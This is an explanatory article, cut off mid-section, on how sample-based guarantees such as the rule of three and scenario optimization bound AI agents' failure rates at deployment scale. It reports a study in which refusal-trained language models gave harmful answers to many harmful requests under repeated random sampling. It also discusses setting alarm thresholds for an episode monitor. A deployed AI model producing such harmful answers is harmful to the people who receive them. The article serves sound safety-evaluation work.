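# What sample-based probabilistic guarantees mean for AI systems deployed at massive scale

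## What does a guarantee drawn from samples say about an AI system?

A sample-based probabilistic guarantee is a statement about how often a system fails, based on a limited number of observed runs. Suppose a company builds an AI agent to handle refund requests, and before release an evaluator tests it on 10,000 requests and finds no faults. The evaluator can then state, with 95% confidence, that the agent mishandles at most about 0.03% of requests. This conclusion is mathematically sound, and the evaluator can reach it without knowing how the agent works inside. But if the company then uses the agent for ten million requests a day, the guarantee still allows for about 3,000 mishandled requests daily.

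Guarantees of this kind are older than modern AI. Medical statisticians use them to judge the risk of operations that have not yet gone wrong. Control engineers have a more general version, the scenario approach, which also covers designs fitted to the sampled cases. These guarantees suit AI because nobody can yet determine a large neural network's failure rate by examining its internals, but anybody with access can run it and count the failures.

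### The quantities involved

An *episode* is one complete run of the system, such as a conversation, an agent's task or a drive. A person or a program judges the episode as a whole and marks it either acceptable or a *violation*, meaning that it broke a requirement the evaluator wrote down beforehand. For the refund agent, the requirement might be that money goes only to the customer who paid. If the agent takes forty steps to settle a request and gets one badly wrong, that is one violation in one episode, and recording it as one error in forty would be misleading.

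The *violation probability*, V, is the probability that a new episode from the same source as the test episodes is a violation. V is unknown, and the test provides evidence about it. V depends on both the agent and the source of requests, so the same agent can have a much larger V for fraudsters than for ordinary shoppers.

The *risk limit*, ε, is the value that the evaluator claims V does not exceed. A poor agent can pass a test by chance, and β bounds the probability that the random test sample leads to a false claim in this way. The *confidence* is 1 − β, so 95% confidence means β = 0.05. N is the number of test episodes, and M is the number of deployment episodes in a stated period. For the refund agent, the period is one day and M is ten million.

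The mathematics also requires the episodes to be *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which means the evaluator must draw them all from one unchanging distribution, with no draw influencing another. If an evaluator writes a hundred requests and rewords each a hundred times, the resulting 10,000 episodes are not all independent, because an agent that handles one wording of a request will probably handle most of the others.

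### From a clean test to a risk limit

An agent that nobody alters during the test has the same probability, 1 − V, of getting through each episode without a violation. Since the episodes are independent, it gets through all N without a violation with probability (1 − V)^N.

If the agent is worse than the evaluator wants to claim, then V is above ε. In that case 1 − V is smaller than 1 − ε, so the agent's chance of a clean test is below (1 − ε)^N. This holds for every V above ε, so the evaluator can use the bound without knowing V.

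What remains is to make this chance as small as the evaluator wishes. Setting (1 − ε)^N equal to β and taking logarithms gives

N = ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For small ε the denominator is very nearly ε itself, so

N ≈ ln(1/β) / ε.

The exact denominator is slightly larger than ε, so the simple formula gives slightly more episodes than necessary.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is ln 20, or 2.996. Rounding that to 3 and solving for ε gives the "rule of three". By this rule, an evaluator who sees no violations in N episodes can claim with 95% confidence that V is at most 3/N. Jovanovic and Levy's *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997) gives the same upper confidence bound for n independent trials in which no event occurs.

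The rule became known through medicine. Hanley set it out in a 1983 paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised doctors to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves. They give the rule for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases without a complication, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes, but at ten cases the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

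Some textbooks use a slightly larger number than 3. A teaching note from the University of York, for example, uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the 3 to about 3.7. The one-sided version better suits an evaluator who only wants to know how bad the agent might be. Both versions apply only when the test finds no violations. A single violation among the N episodes raises the one-sided 95% limit from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

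Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra episodes than lowering the risk limit, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β but in direct proportion to 1/ε. The refund agent's limit of 0.0003 takes 10,000 clean episodes at 95% confidence and about 46,000 at 99.9999%. To show at 95% confidence that the agent commits no more than one violation a day on average, the evaluator would need ε = 1/10,000,000. That requires thirty million clean episodes before deployment, equal to three days of the agent's expected traffic.

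### What 10,000 clean episodes rule out

For N = 10,000 the rule gives ε = 0.0003, and multiplying by ten million episodes a day gives the 3,000 violations. This is an upper bound. The agent may do far better, but this test can't show whether it does. For several possible values of V, the table below gives the average number of violations a day and the chance that the agent passes the test with no violations.

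| True V | Violations a day in ten million episodes, on average | Chance of 10,000 clean test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.0003 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.005% |

The test is effective at the bottom of the table, where an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes has almost no chance of passing. It is weak in the middle, where an agent that will mishandle a thousand requests a day has a better than one in three chance of a perfect record. At the top, it hardly distinguishes between agents, since those with ten violations a day and those with a hundred both nearly always pass.

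### Two misreadings

When a test finds no violations, the best single estimate of V is zero, according to the York note. But that estimate comes with an interval, which Eypasch and colleagues wanted surgeons to look at, so V may be above zero even after a clean test. Language models call for particular caution because their output is partly random, so the same request can get a harmless answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday.

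Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test set, to five models trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always picking its most probable next word. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to five requests (1.6%). When they let the model choose its words at random in the usual way and collected 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

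The Llama result probably arises because many requests have a small but nonzero probability of producing a harmful answer, which a test with N = 1 will usually miss. False alarms could produce a similar result, since a program judged the answers, and wrongly flagging one answer in 10,000 would eventually flag most of the requests. But the same program left more than four fifths of the requests unflagged for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms cannot explain most of the Llama result unless the program is much more error-prone on Llama's answers.

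The 95% confidence level is how often the testing procedure avoids a false claim. The other misreading takes it to mean that 95% of episodes are safe. An agent that failed in one episode out of twenty would mishandle half a million refund requests a day, and the test rules that out with near certainty. ε determines the claimed share of acceptable episodes, which here is at least 99.97%. Decision Science News illustrated the meaning of the confidence level with a simulation in which the true probabilities were known to be 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. With 95% intervals, about 95% of the upper limits should be above the true value. In the other 5% or so, the upper limit would be below the true value, and the evaluator would be telling people something false.

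Many people who avoid the first two mistakes will still misread 95% as the probability that this particular agent meets the limit. If developers submit a thousand agents, each with V = 0.0004, a little over the limit of 0.0003, about eighteen will pass the test by luck. All eighteen certificates will be false, even though the procedure met its guarantee by passing fewer than 5% of the bad agents. How much to trust a certificate depends on what share of the submitted agents were good, and the test episodes contain no information about that.

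### How large deployment is

Ten million episodes a day is a modest figure for a leading service. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimates that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 61.35 billion web and app sessions in September 2026, or about two billion a day, and that six chatbots together had 76 billion that month. Graphite is an outside firm and OpenAI may count differently, but a session is closer to an episode than a single message is. OpenAI has usually given its daily figures in messages. Its latest such figure, from August 2025, was over three billion, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025).

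Use has grown a good deal since. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese recap of its developer conference. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the company also found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. An evaluator who calculates the permitted number of violations from release-day traffic will therefore soon have too low a number, even if V stays the same.

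Safety test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At two billion sessions a day, ChatGPT handles 10,000 sessions in less than half a second. If a service of that size passed a clean test of 1,000 episodes, the upper limit under the rule of three would be six million violations a day. After a clean test of 10,000 episodes, it would be 600,000. A clean test on StrongREJECT's 313 requests would give a limit of about 1%, but only for similar requests, because all of StrongREJECT's requests ask for something harmful and most chatbot users do not.

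Test sets could be bigger, and a company can afford millions of automatic runs for short conversations. Large test sets are harder to run when each episode is a day's work by an agent or when a human expert has to read the result. Jones and colleagues also point out that better test questions would not close the gap. Even if the test queries come from exactly the same distribution as the deployment queries, a test can miss failures that appear in deployment, because deployment involves so many more attempts.

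So the evaluator's statement about 0.03% can be correct and still leave most of the company's questions unanswered. The company still needs to work out how likely a day, or a year, without a serious failure would be if V were really 0.0001. The ten million episodes come from copies of one model, and if the copies share a flaw, the violations might occur steadily or all on the same afternoon. Customers' requests may differ from the test requests, especially once some customers have found the agent's weaknesses. Someone also has to decide whether 3,000 wrong refunds a day are acceptable, and would presumably decide differently if the agent were dispensing medicines.

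## How does scenario theory turn a finite sample into a risk bound?

The rule of three assumes that the agent was finished before the test began. Engineers often have only one set of recorded or simulated cases. They want to use all of it to design something, but they also have to say how often the design will fail on new cases. The scenario approach lets them do both, and testing a finished agent is its simplest instance.

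### The scenario program

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the approach in the mid-2000s for problems in which a design must cope with uncertain conditions, such as a controller for an aircraft whose aerodynamics nobody knows exactly. The possible conditions are usually infinite in number, and finding the best design that copes with all of them is often beyond any computer. Calafiore and Campi proposed drawing N conditions at random and choosing the best design that copes with those. This smaller problem is the *scenario program*:

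minimise c(x) subject to x ∈ X₁, x ∈ X₂, …, x ∈ X_N.

Here x is the decision, a list of d numbers that the designer chooses. Its cost is c(x), and X_i is the set of decisions acceptable in sampled case i.

*The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) gives an example with 1,650 points drawn from an unknown distribution. The designer looks for the narrowest straight strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. The points might be past deliveries, with distance on the horizontal axis and delivery time on the vertical axis, so that the strip gives a range of times for any distance. The designer sets three numbers (the strip's slope, height and half-width), so d = 3. The optimization minimizes the half-width, and each point adds one constraint, that the strip must contain it.

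The violation probability now depends on the decision x, so V(x) is the probability that x is unacceptable in a new case. For the strip, it is the probability that a new point falls outside the strip.

A *support constraint* is a sampled case whose removal would change the decision. Most of the 1,650 points lie well inside the strip, and removing them would not move it. Only the three points on its edges are support constraints. *Convex* problems typically have few support constraints. In these problems, any weighted average of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, and any local minimum of the cost is a global minimum. A convex problem with d decision variables never has more than d support constraints, however many cases the designer samples.

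Campi and Garatti proved that for every convex problem, whatever the distribution of the cases,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. The right-hand side is the β of the guarantee. The two sides are equal for *fully supported* problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one, so improving the bound requires further assumptions about the problem.

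The strip is fully supported. With N = 1,650, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 10⁻⁵, so the designer can be 99.999% confident that the strip misses at most 1% of new points. Calafiore and Campi's earlier bound, C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), gives 48.4 for the same strip, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

### Where the formula comes from

The reasoning is easiest to follow with one decision variable. Suppose the company from the refund example adds a monitor that gives every episode a suspicion score. It runs the monitor on N ordinary episodes and sets the alarm threshold at the highest score. This is a scenario program with d = 1 because the company chooses one number, the lowest threshold that no sampled score exceeds. Here, V is the probability that a new ordinary episode sets off the alarm.

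The next score exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(N + 1). The N old scores and the new one come from the same distribution, so each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the highest (ignoring ties). With N = 10,000 and ten million ordinary episodes a day, the company should expect about 1,000 false alarms a day.

The same argument works for the strip. Suppose we draw N + 1 points, set one aside at random and fit the strip to the rest. The strip misses the point we set aside exactly when that point is one of the three that would support a strip around all N + 1, which has probability 3/(N + 1). For convex problems in general, the average of V is at most d/(N + 1), with equality when the problem is fully supported. In *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, Calafiore (2026) attributes the whole family of formulas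 to this mechanism, in which a new case is a violation exactly when it would have become one of the cases that determine the decision.

An unlucky sample can give a V far above the average, so the average alone is not a guarantee. To get the whole distribution of V, Campi and Garatti take m cases, for any m ≥ d, and consider the design that uses only the first d. If this design has violation probability v, the other m − d cases all satisfy it with probability (1 − v)^(m−d). If they all do, the first d cases are the support constraints of the full problem, and otherwise some other group of d cases is. Exactly one of the C(m,d) possible groups supports the full problem's design, and i.i.d. sampling makes each group equally likely to be that one. The average of (1 − v)^(m−d) is therefore 1/C(m,d) for every m ≥ d.

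The only distribution with all these averages is P(v ≤ α) = α^d. For the alarm, a threshold set from a single score therefore has a violation probability that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Now return to N cases. V exceeds ε when one of the C(N,d) groups supports the design and that group's violation probability is above ε. Adding up over the groups gives

P(V > ε) = C(N,d) ∫ (1 − α)^(N−d) d α^(d−1) dα, integrated from ε to 1,

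and repeated integration by parts turns the integral into the theorem's sum. The expression under the integral, together with C(N,d), is the density of a Beta(d, N − d + 1) distribution, so this is the distribution of V. Its mean is d/(N + 1), as the shorter argument found. For the strip, the mean is 3/1,651, or about 0.18%. The 1% limit is more than five times higher because it has to hold for all but one sample in 100,000.

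Some convex problems have fewer than d support constraints in some samples. For these, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution into a ball until it touches d constraints. The ball violates at least as many cases as the solution at its centre, so a bound for the ball also holds for the solution. Problems in which constraints coincide need a more technical argument, which shifts the constraints slightly at random and then lets the shifts shrink to zero.

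For the alarm threshold, V follows a Beta(1, N) distribution, so P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)^N. The company can therefore be 95% confident that its threshold will cause at most 3,000 false alarms a day. The average over all the thresholds it might have ended up with is 1,000 a day.

If the company wants a more sensitive alarm, it can ignore the r highest scores and use the next one as the threshold. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that V then follows a Beta(r + 1, N − r) distribution with mean (r + 1)/(N + 1). Their result matches a standard one in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set ranges for future ones. With r = 9, the company would average 10,000 false alarms a day, with a 95% upper limit of about 15,700. It has to choose r before seeing the scores, because the formula assumes r is fixed.

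### Designing from a sample and testing on one

When an engineer designs from a sample, V is random, because a different 1,650 points would have given a different strip with a different violation probability. β is the probability of drawing a sample that leads to a strip whose violation probability is above the acceptable limit. If an evaluator is instead testing a finished agent, V is already fixed and only the choice of test episodes is random.

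The two situations still share a formula. If an acceptable episode scores 0 and a violation scores 1, the evaluator's decision can be the smallest number that no test score exceeds. After a clean test, this number is 0, and a new episode's score exceeds it exactly when the episode is a violation. If the test contains a violation, the number is 1, which no score can exceed, so no false claim is possible. Choosing this number is a convex scenario program with one variable, so the theorem's sum reduces to its first term, (1 − ε)^N, the expression that led to the rule of three.

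The designer chose the strip to contain all 1,650 points, so they are not independent tests of it. An evaluator who counted them as clean tests and applied the rule of three would claim with 95% confidence that V is at most 0.18%. According to the Beta distribution, V is above 0.18% in about 42% of samples, so that claim would be false about eight times as often as the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

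Fitting a design to the sample moderately increases the sample size needed. If somebody had drawn the strip before seeing any data, 1,146 new points, all inside it, would have been enough to claim a risk of at most 1% at β = 10⁻⁵. The fitted strip needs about 500 more.

### When the test finds violations

An evaluator who finds k violations in N episodes can still state a limit on V. The limit is the ε that solves

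Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summed from i = 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability that an agent with V = ε produces at most k violations. The resulting bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. The left-hand side is also the theorem's sum with k + 1 in place of d, and O'Sullivan and colleagues get the same sum for an alarm that ignores the k highest scores.

The evaluator doesn't need to know k in advance. For any V, the claim can be false only if the test produces too few violations for an agent with that V, and the formula keeps the total probability of those results below β. The limits below are for 10,000 test episodes, 95% confidence and the refund agent's ten million requests a day.

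| Violations in the test | Observed rate | 95% limit on V | Violations a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00030 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00047 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.00105 | 10,500 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.0029 | 29,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0118 | 118,000 |

The limit is nearly five times the observed rate with one violation, but only 18% above it with a hundred. A test therefore measures low failure rates much less precisely than high ones.

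The bound applies only to the agent the company tested. If the company finds five violations and repairs the agent until those five episodes pass, it has used the test episodes to design the agent, just as the strip's designer used the points. It needs to test the repaired agent on new episodes before it can claim the limit in the top row.

### How many episodes a claim needs

For a clean test of a finished agent, the table gives the smallest N that supports each pair of ε and β.

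| Risk limit ε | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 | 138,149 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 690,773 | 1,381,545 |

Each step down the table multiplies N by ten, while moving from the left-hand column of results to the right-hand one makes β 50,000 times smaller and multiplies N by only 4.6. Higher confidence therefore requires relatively few extra samples, as Garatti and Campi point out in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*. For this reason, scenario theorists use much higher confidence than the 95% customary in medicine. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), which presents free software for such problems, gives 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ as typical values of β.

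A few extra decision variables increase the required number of cases only moderately. Campi and Garatti calculate that a convex design with d = 10 decision variables needs 2,942 cases for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, about 2.6 times the 1,146 needed for a finished design. The older bound required 8,675. For larger d, the requirement becomes closer to proportional to d, which matters a good deal when d is in the billions.

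### When the number of support constraints is unknown in advance

*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power stations, points out that the theorem's proofs use convexity only to show that there are at most d support constraints. If an engineer can show in another way that there are at most h, the same bound holds with h in place of d, provided that the support constraints alone are enough to reproduce the decision.

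Without convexity, there may be no useful h. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi's *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* illustrates a problem with six constraints in which removing any one changes the solution. For problems with whole-number decisions, such as how many machines to switch on, earlier researchers found a limit, but it is very large.

Campi and colleagues therefore wait until the decision is made. The engineer solves the problem, looks for a small group of the sampled cases that would have led to the same decision on its own, and counts them. This count is the *complexity*, k, and the risk limit depends on it:

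ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k)).

With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, a decision that depends on six cases has a risk bound of 5.4%, and one that depends on eleven has a bound of 7.7%. The theorem now covers any fixed procedure, not only optimisation, that turns a sample into a single decision acceptable in every sampled case.

To find such a group, the engineer can remove the cases one at a time, solve the problem again after each removal, and put a case back only if the decision has changed. This requires solving the problem N more times, which may be slow, and it may not find the smallest group. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) describes finding the smallest group as potentially a very hard combinatorial problem. A larger group still gives a valid but weaker limit.

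Waiting has two costs. The engineer can't work out beforehand how many cases will be enough for a given ε, because the limit depends on a complexity that only the sample reveals. The limit is also higher than it would be if the complexity were known beforehand, because the formula has to divide β among all the values that k might take. Campi and Garatti have since found a sharper function that reduces this second cost. In the version that Wooding and colleagues use, ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

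(β/N) Σ C(m,k) t^(m−k) = C(N,k) t^(N−k), summed from m = k to N − 1.

For six cases out of 1,000, the newer function gives a bound of about 3.1% instead of 5.4%. The 2008 theorem would give about 2.5% for a convex problem with d = 6, so there is little room for further improvement. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that the newer function cannot be improved in general. The proof covers every procedure that selects a subset of the data and would select the same subset if some or all of the unselected cases were missing.

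Observed complexity is useful for convex problems too. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, note that many practical problems have fewer support constraints than variables, which makes a limit based on d too pessimistic. If the support constraints alone reproduce the decision, the theory also gives a lower limit on V, and both limits approach k/N as the sample grows. For example, a design determined by 60 of 10,000 cases probably fails in about 0.6% of new ones.

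β limits the rate of false claims across all samples, whatever their complexity, so the 3.1% limit could be false more often than that among samples with a complexity of six. Paccagnan and Tirlea's proof contains an extreme example, built to make the bound as tight as possible. With β = 0.05, the selected subset is the entire sample in about 95% of samples, and the formula returns an uninformative limit of 100%. In the other 5%, the subset is smaller and the formula returns an informative limit, which is always false. Real problems are unlikely to be this extreme, but Calafiore shows that the observed complexity alone can't rule out such a case. A claim about samples with k = 6 also requires knowing how the probability of that complexity changes as the sample grows.

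### Checking a requirement that the design ignored

Engineers often want to know whether a finished design has a property they didn't design for. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) show in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* that the cases used to make the design can be enough to find out, without testing it on new ones.

They count the sampled cases in which the design fails the new requirement, add the cases that support the design, and use the total as the complexity k in ε(k). Adding the support cases corrects for the engineer having already fitted the design to this sample. The new requirement can be almost anything, but the engineer has to define it without looking at the sample.

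They try this on a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, with seven uncertain aerodynamic parameters. They draw 2,000 versions of the aircraft and compute a controller that keeps all of them stable with a penalty of at most 12.04. The penalty combines how far the aircraft strays with how much control input it needs. Four versions support the design, which gives a risk limit of 1.53% at β = 10⁻⁷. They also bound the risk that the penalty exceeds 9.63, a fifth lower. The stricter condition they use to guarantee a penalty of at most 9.63 fails in 71 of the 2,000 versions. Adding the four support cases gives 75, for a risk limit of 6.94%.

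The limit is about twice the observed failure rate of 3.55%. Much of that gap comes from the very high confidence, but the engineers needed no further cases to get the limit. Avoiding further cases is valuable when each one is an expensive experiment, and less so when another thousand simulations take a minute.

### Neural networks

A neural network's decision variables are its weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Angell and colleagues' experiment, has about eight billion of them. The 2008 theorem does not help certify such a network from its training data. If N is smaller than d, the theorem's sum covers every possible number of violations and equals 1, so the bound shows only that a probability is at most 1. Even bringing the average d/(N + 1) down to 1% would require about 800 billion independent cases.

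Even that many would not be enough, because the theorem's conditions fail. Network training is not a convex problem, so the number of weights does not limit the number of support constraints. Training also seldom satisfies every example, and its result can depend on the random starting weights and the order of the data. The complexity approach does not require convexity, but ordinary training lets nearly every example influence the weights a little, so the complexity is close to N and the risk bound is close to 100%.

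Dario Paccagnan and colleagues got around this by changing how the network learns. Their method, Pick-to-Learn, tests an initial model on all the data. It moves the example with the largest error into a small training set, trains the model on that set, and tests it again on the rest. In the version described in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), the method repeats these steps until the model makes no errors on the remaining examples. The final network depends only on the picked examples, so their number serves as the complexity.

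According to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), deep networks had no such scheme until recently. In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues extend the method to control problems and stress that it needs no separate test data. But Pick-to-Learn retrains the model after every pick, which would be very expensive for a large language model, and its bound is useful only if a small share of the data is enough to get the rest right. Another method, SPoRt, brings scenario theory to reinforcement learning.

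Testing a finished network avoids all of these difficulties. Once developers stop changing the weights, the network has a single fixed V for a given source of episodes, and the evaluator can calculate the limit without d or any assumption about how training worked. The 10,000 clean refund requests support the limit of 0.0003 for an agent with a trillion weights just as well as for a ten-line program, but only if they are independent draws that the developers kept out of training and tuning. Reusing requests from training or tuning would be like testing the strip on the points that had shaped it.

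## How does a small risk per episode add up over millions of episodes?

A refund agent with V = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of completing a 10,000-episode test without a violation. In deployment, 10,000 requests arrive every 86 seconds, so the same agent commits a violation about that often on average.

### Expected violations and the chance of at least one

Each deployment episode adds V to the expected number of violations, so M episodes produce MV violations on average. As in a clean test, M independent episodes are all acceptable with probability (1 − V)^M, so

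P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − V)^M ≈ 1 − e^(−MV).

The approximation is very close when V is small. The table gives the expected number of violations, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

| V | M = 1,000 | M = 100,000 | M = 10 million | M = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 (63%) | 100 (≈100%) | 10,000 (≈100%) | 1,000,000 (≈100%) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 (9.5%) | 10 (99.995%) | 1,000 (≈100%) | 100,000 (≈100%) |
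| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 (1%) | 1 (63%) | 100 (≈100%) | 10,000 (≈100%) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 10 (99.995%) | 1,000 (≈100%) |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.01 (1%) | 1 (63%) | 100 (≈100%) |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 (0.001%) | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 10 (99.995%) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001 (0.0001%) | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.01 (1%) | 1 (63%) |

The chance of at least one violation depends on the product MV, so an agent that becomes a hundred times safer but is used a hundred times as much is about as likely to cause a violation as before. When MV is below about 0.1, the chance is nearly equal to MV. At MV = 1, there is an average of one violation per period, but the chance of at least one is only 63% because some periods have two or more and others have none.

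Once MV is above 10, at least one violation is practically certain, so the company should consider how many violations to expect instead. With V = 0.0001, the refund agent mishandles an average of 1,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the daily count falls between roughly 940 and 1,060 on 95% of days. The chance of a day with none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

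The average number of violations, MV, is correct whether or not the episodes are independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one violation assumes independence. If copies of the agent share a flaw that affects many requests at once, the same yearly total may be concentrated in a few days. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats each language model response as an independent trial to convert measured failure rates into expected incidents. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that correlated responses would make the stated uncertainty too small.

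### How much testing a clean day requires

Suppose the company wants a day with no mishandled requests and will accept a 5% chance of missing that target. The evaluator then needs a risk limit for which (1 − ε)^M = 0.95. A clean test establishes a limit with 95% confidence when (1 − ε)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing one by the other removes ε:

N/M = ln(1/0.05) / ln(1/0.95) = 2.996/0.0513 ≈ 58.4.

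So the evaluator needs about 584 million clean test episodes, or 58 days of traffic, to make this claim about a single day, and 213 billion, or 58 years of traffic, to make it about a year. At Graphite's estimate of two billion ChatGPT sessions a day, the claim about one day would take about 117 billion clean sessions.

The ratio is easier to understand if we treat each day as one episode and count it as a violation if anything goes wrong that day. The rule for a clean test then applies to days instead of requests, so the evaluator needs 59 clean days to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of days go wrong.

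A company willing to expect up to one violation in M episodes needs ε = 1/M, and therefore N ≈ 3M. For the refund agent, N is the thirty million episodes calculated earlier, about a nineteenth of what a day with no violations requires. But the claim is much weaker, because an agent exactly at this limit has a 63% chance of at least one violation a day.

Raising confidence again takes fewer additional test episodes than lowering risk. Requiring 99% confidence raises the ratio from 58 to 90, while allowing only a 1% chance of a bad day instead raises it to 298.

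### Predicting the next M episodes

The company may instead want to predict how likely the next M episodes are to be clean, given that the last N were. The guarantee supports only a very weak prediction. An agent with V = ε has probability β of passing the test, and the same probability of getting through another N episodes cleanly. With β = 0.05, a clean test therefore lets the evaluator say with 95% confidence only that the agent has at least a 5% chance of completing another N clean episodes.

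A more useful prediction requires a distribution for V. When a company fits a design to a sample, as with the alarm threshold or the strip, scenario theory supplies the Beta distribution. Averaging (1 − V)^M over it gives

P(no violation in the next M episodes) = C(N,d) / C(N+M,d).

A counting argument gives the same result without an integral. If the design is fitted to all N + M cases at once, the original design satisfies the M new cases exactly when none of them is a support constraint in the combined problem. Every group of d cases is equally likely to be the supporting group, and C(N,d) of the C(N+M,d) possible groups lie entirely within the original N. The probability that the original design satisfies all M new cases is therefore C(N,d)/C(N+M,d) for fully supported convex problems, and at least that for other convex problems.

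*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) uses the full distribution of the number of violations among new cases. This formula gives the probability of zero violations in that distribution. The paper's method fits a design to a small sample, checks it on many new cases, and starts again if too many fail. Checking a case takes much less computation than designing with it. In one control problem, the method reduced the design sample from 10,440 cases to 2,000 and the average computing time from 2,790 seconds to 224.

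For d = 1 the formula becomes N/(N + M). If the company sets its alarm threshold at the highest of 10,000 ordinary scores, the chance of no false alarms in the next million ordinary episodes is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. The average V for such thresholds is about 0.0001, and an alarm with exactly that V would have practically no chance of going a million episodes without a false alarm. The 1% comes from samples that happen to contain a score so high that V is below about one in a million. Designs with more support constraints have lower chances. The strip fitted to 1,650 points has a one in eight chance of containing all of the next 1,650, compared with one in two for a design with a single support constraint.

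A finished agent has one fixed V, so sampling does not give a distribution for V. The evaluator has to choose a distribution, called a *prior*, before the test and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for software that runs continuously and fails at a constant but unknown rate. They found that after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. The formula is the same as N/(N + M), with hours in place of episodes.

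This result assumes a prior in which all failure rates, from zero upwards, are equally plausible before the test. That prior is not a proper probability distribution, because its total would be infinite, but the distribution after the test is proper. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is "rather unrealistic". They chose it because a more common way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when a test finds no failures.

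For separate episodes, *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) gives a formula that works with any prior. The chance that the next M episodes are clean is the prior average of (1 − V)^(N+M) divided by the prior average of (1 − V)^N. If V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1), which is almost the same as before. But this prior implies even odds, before the test, that the agent fails more than half its episodes, and few people would think that of an agent that is nearly ready for release. Other priors give different results. For example, an evaluator who was certain that V was 1/N would put the chance of another N clean episodes at 37%.

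A stronger prior doesn't make a short test more informative. Littlewood and Strigini consider an evaluator who sees 1,000 failure-free hours and concludes that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. With one of the priors they tried, the evaluator must have given it a 46% chance before the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a later scheme by Bishop and colleagues that applies this kind of prediction to gradual release, tying each stage of a self-driving car's deployment to a cautious bound on failure-free operation over a limited future period.

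### Passing the test and then failing

An evaluator who would rather not choose a prior can calculate how often an agent with a given V would pass the test and then commit a violation in deployment. The probability of both is

(1 − V)^N × [1 − (1 − V)^M].

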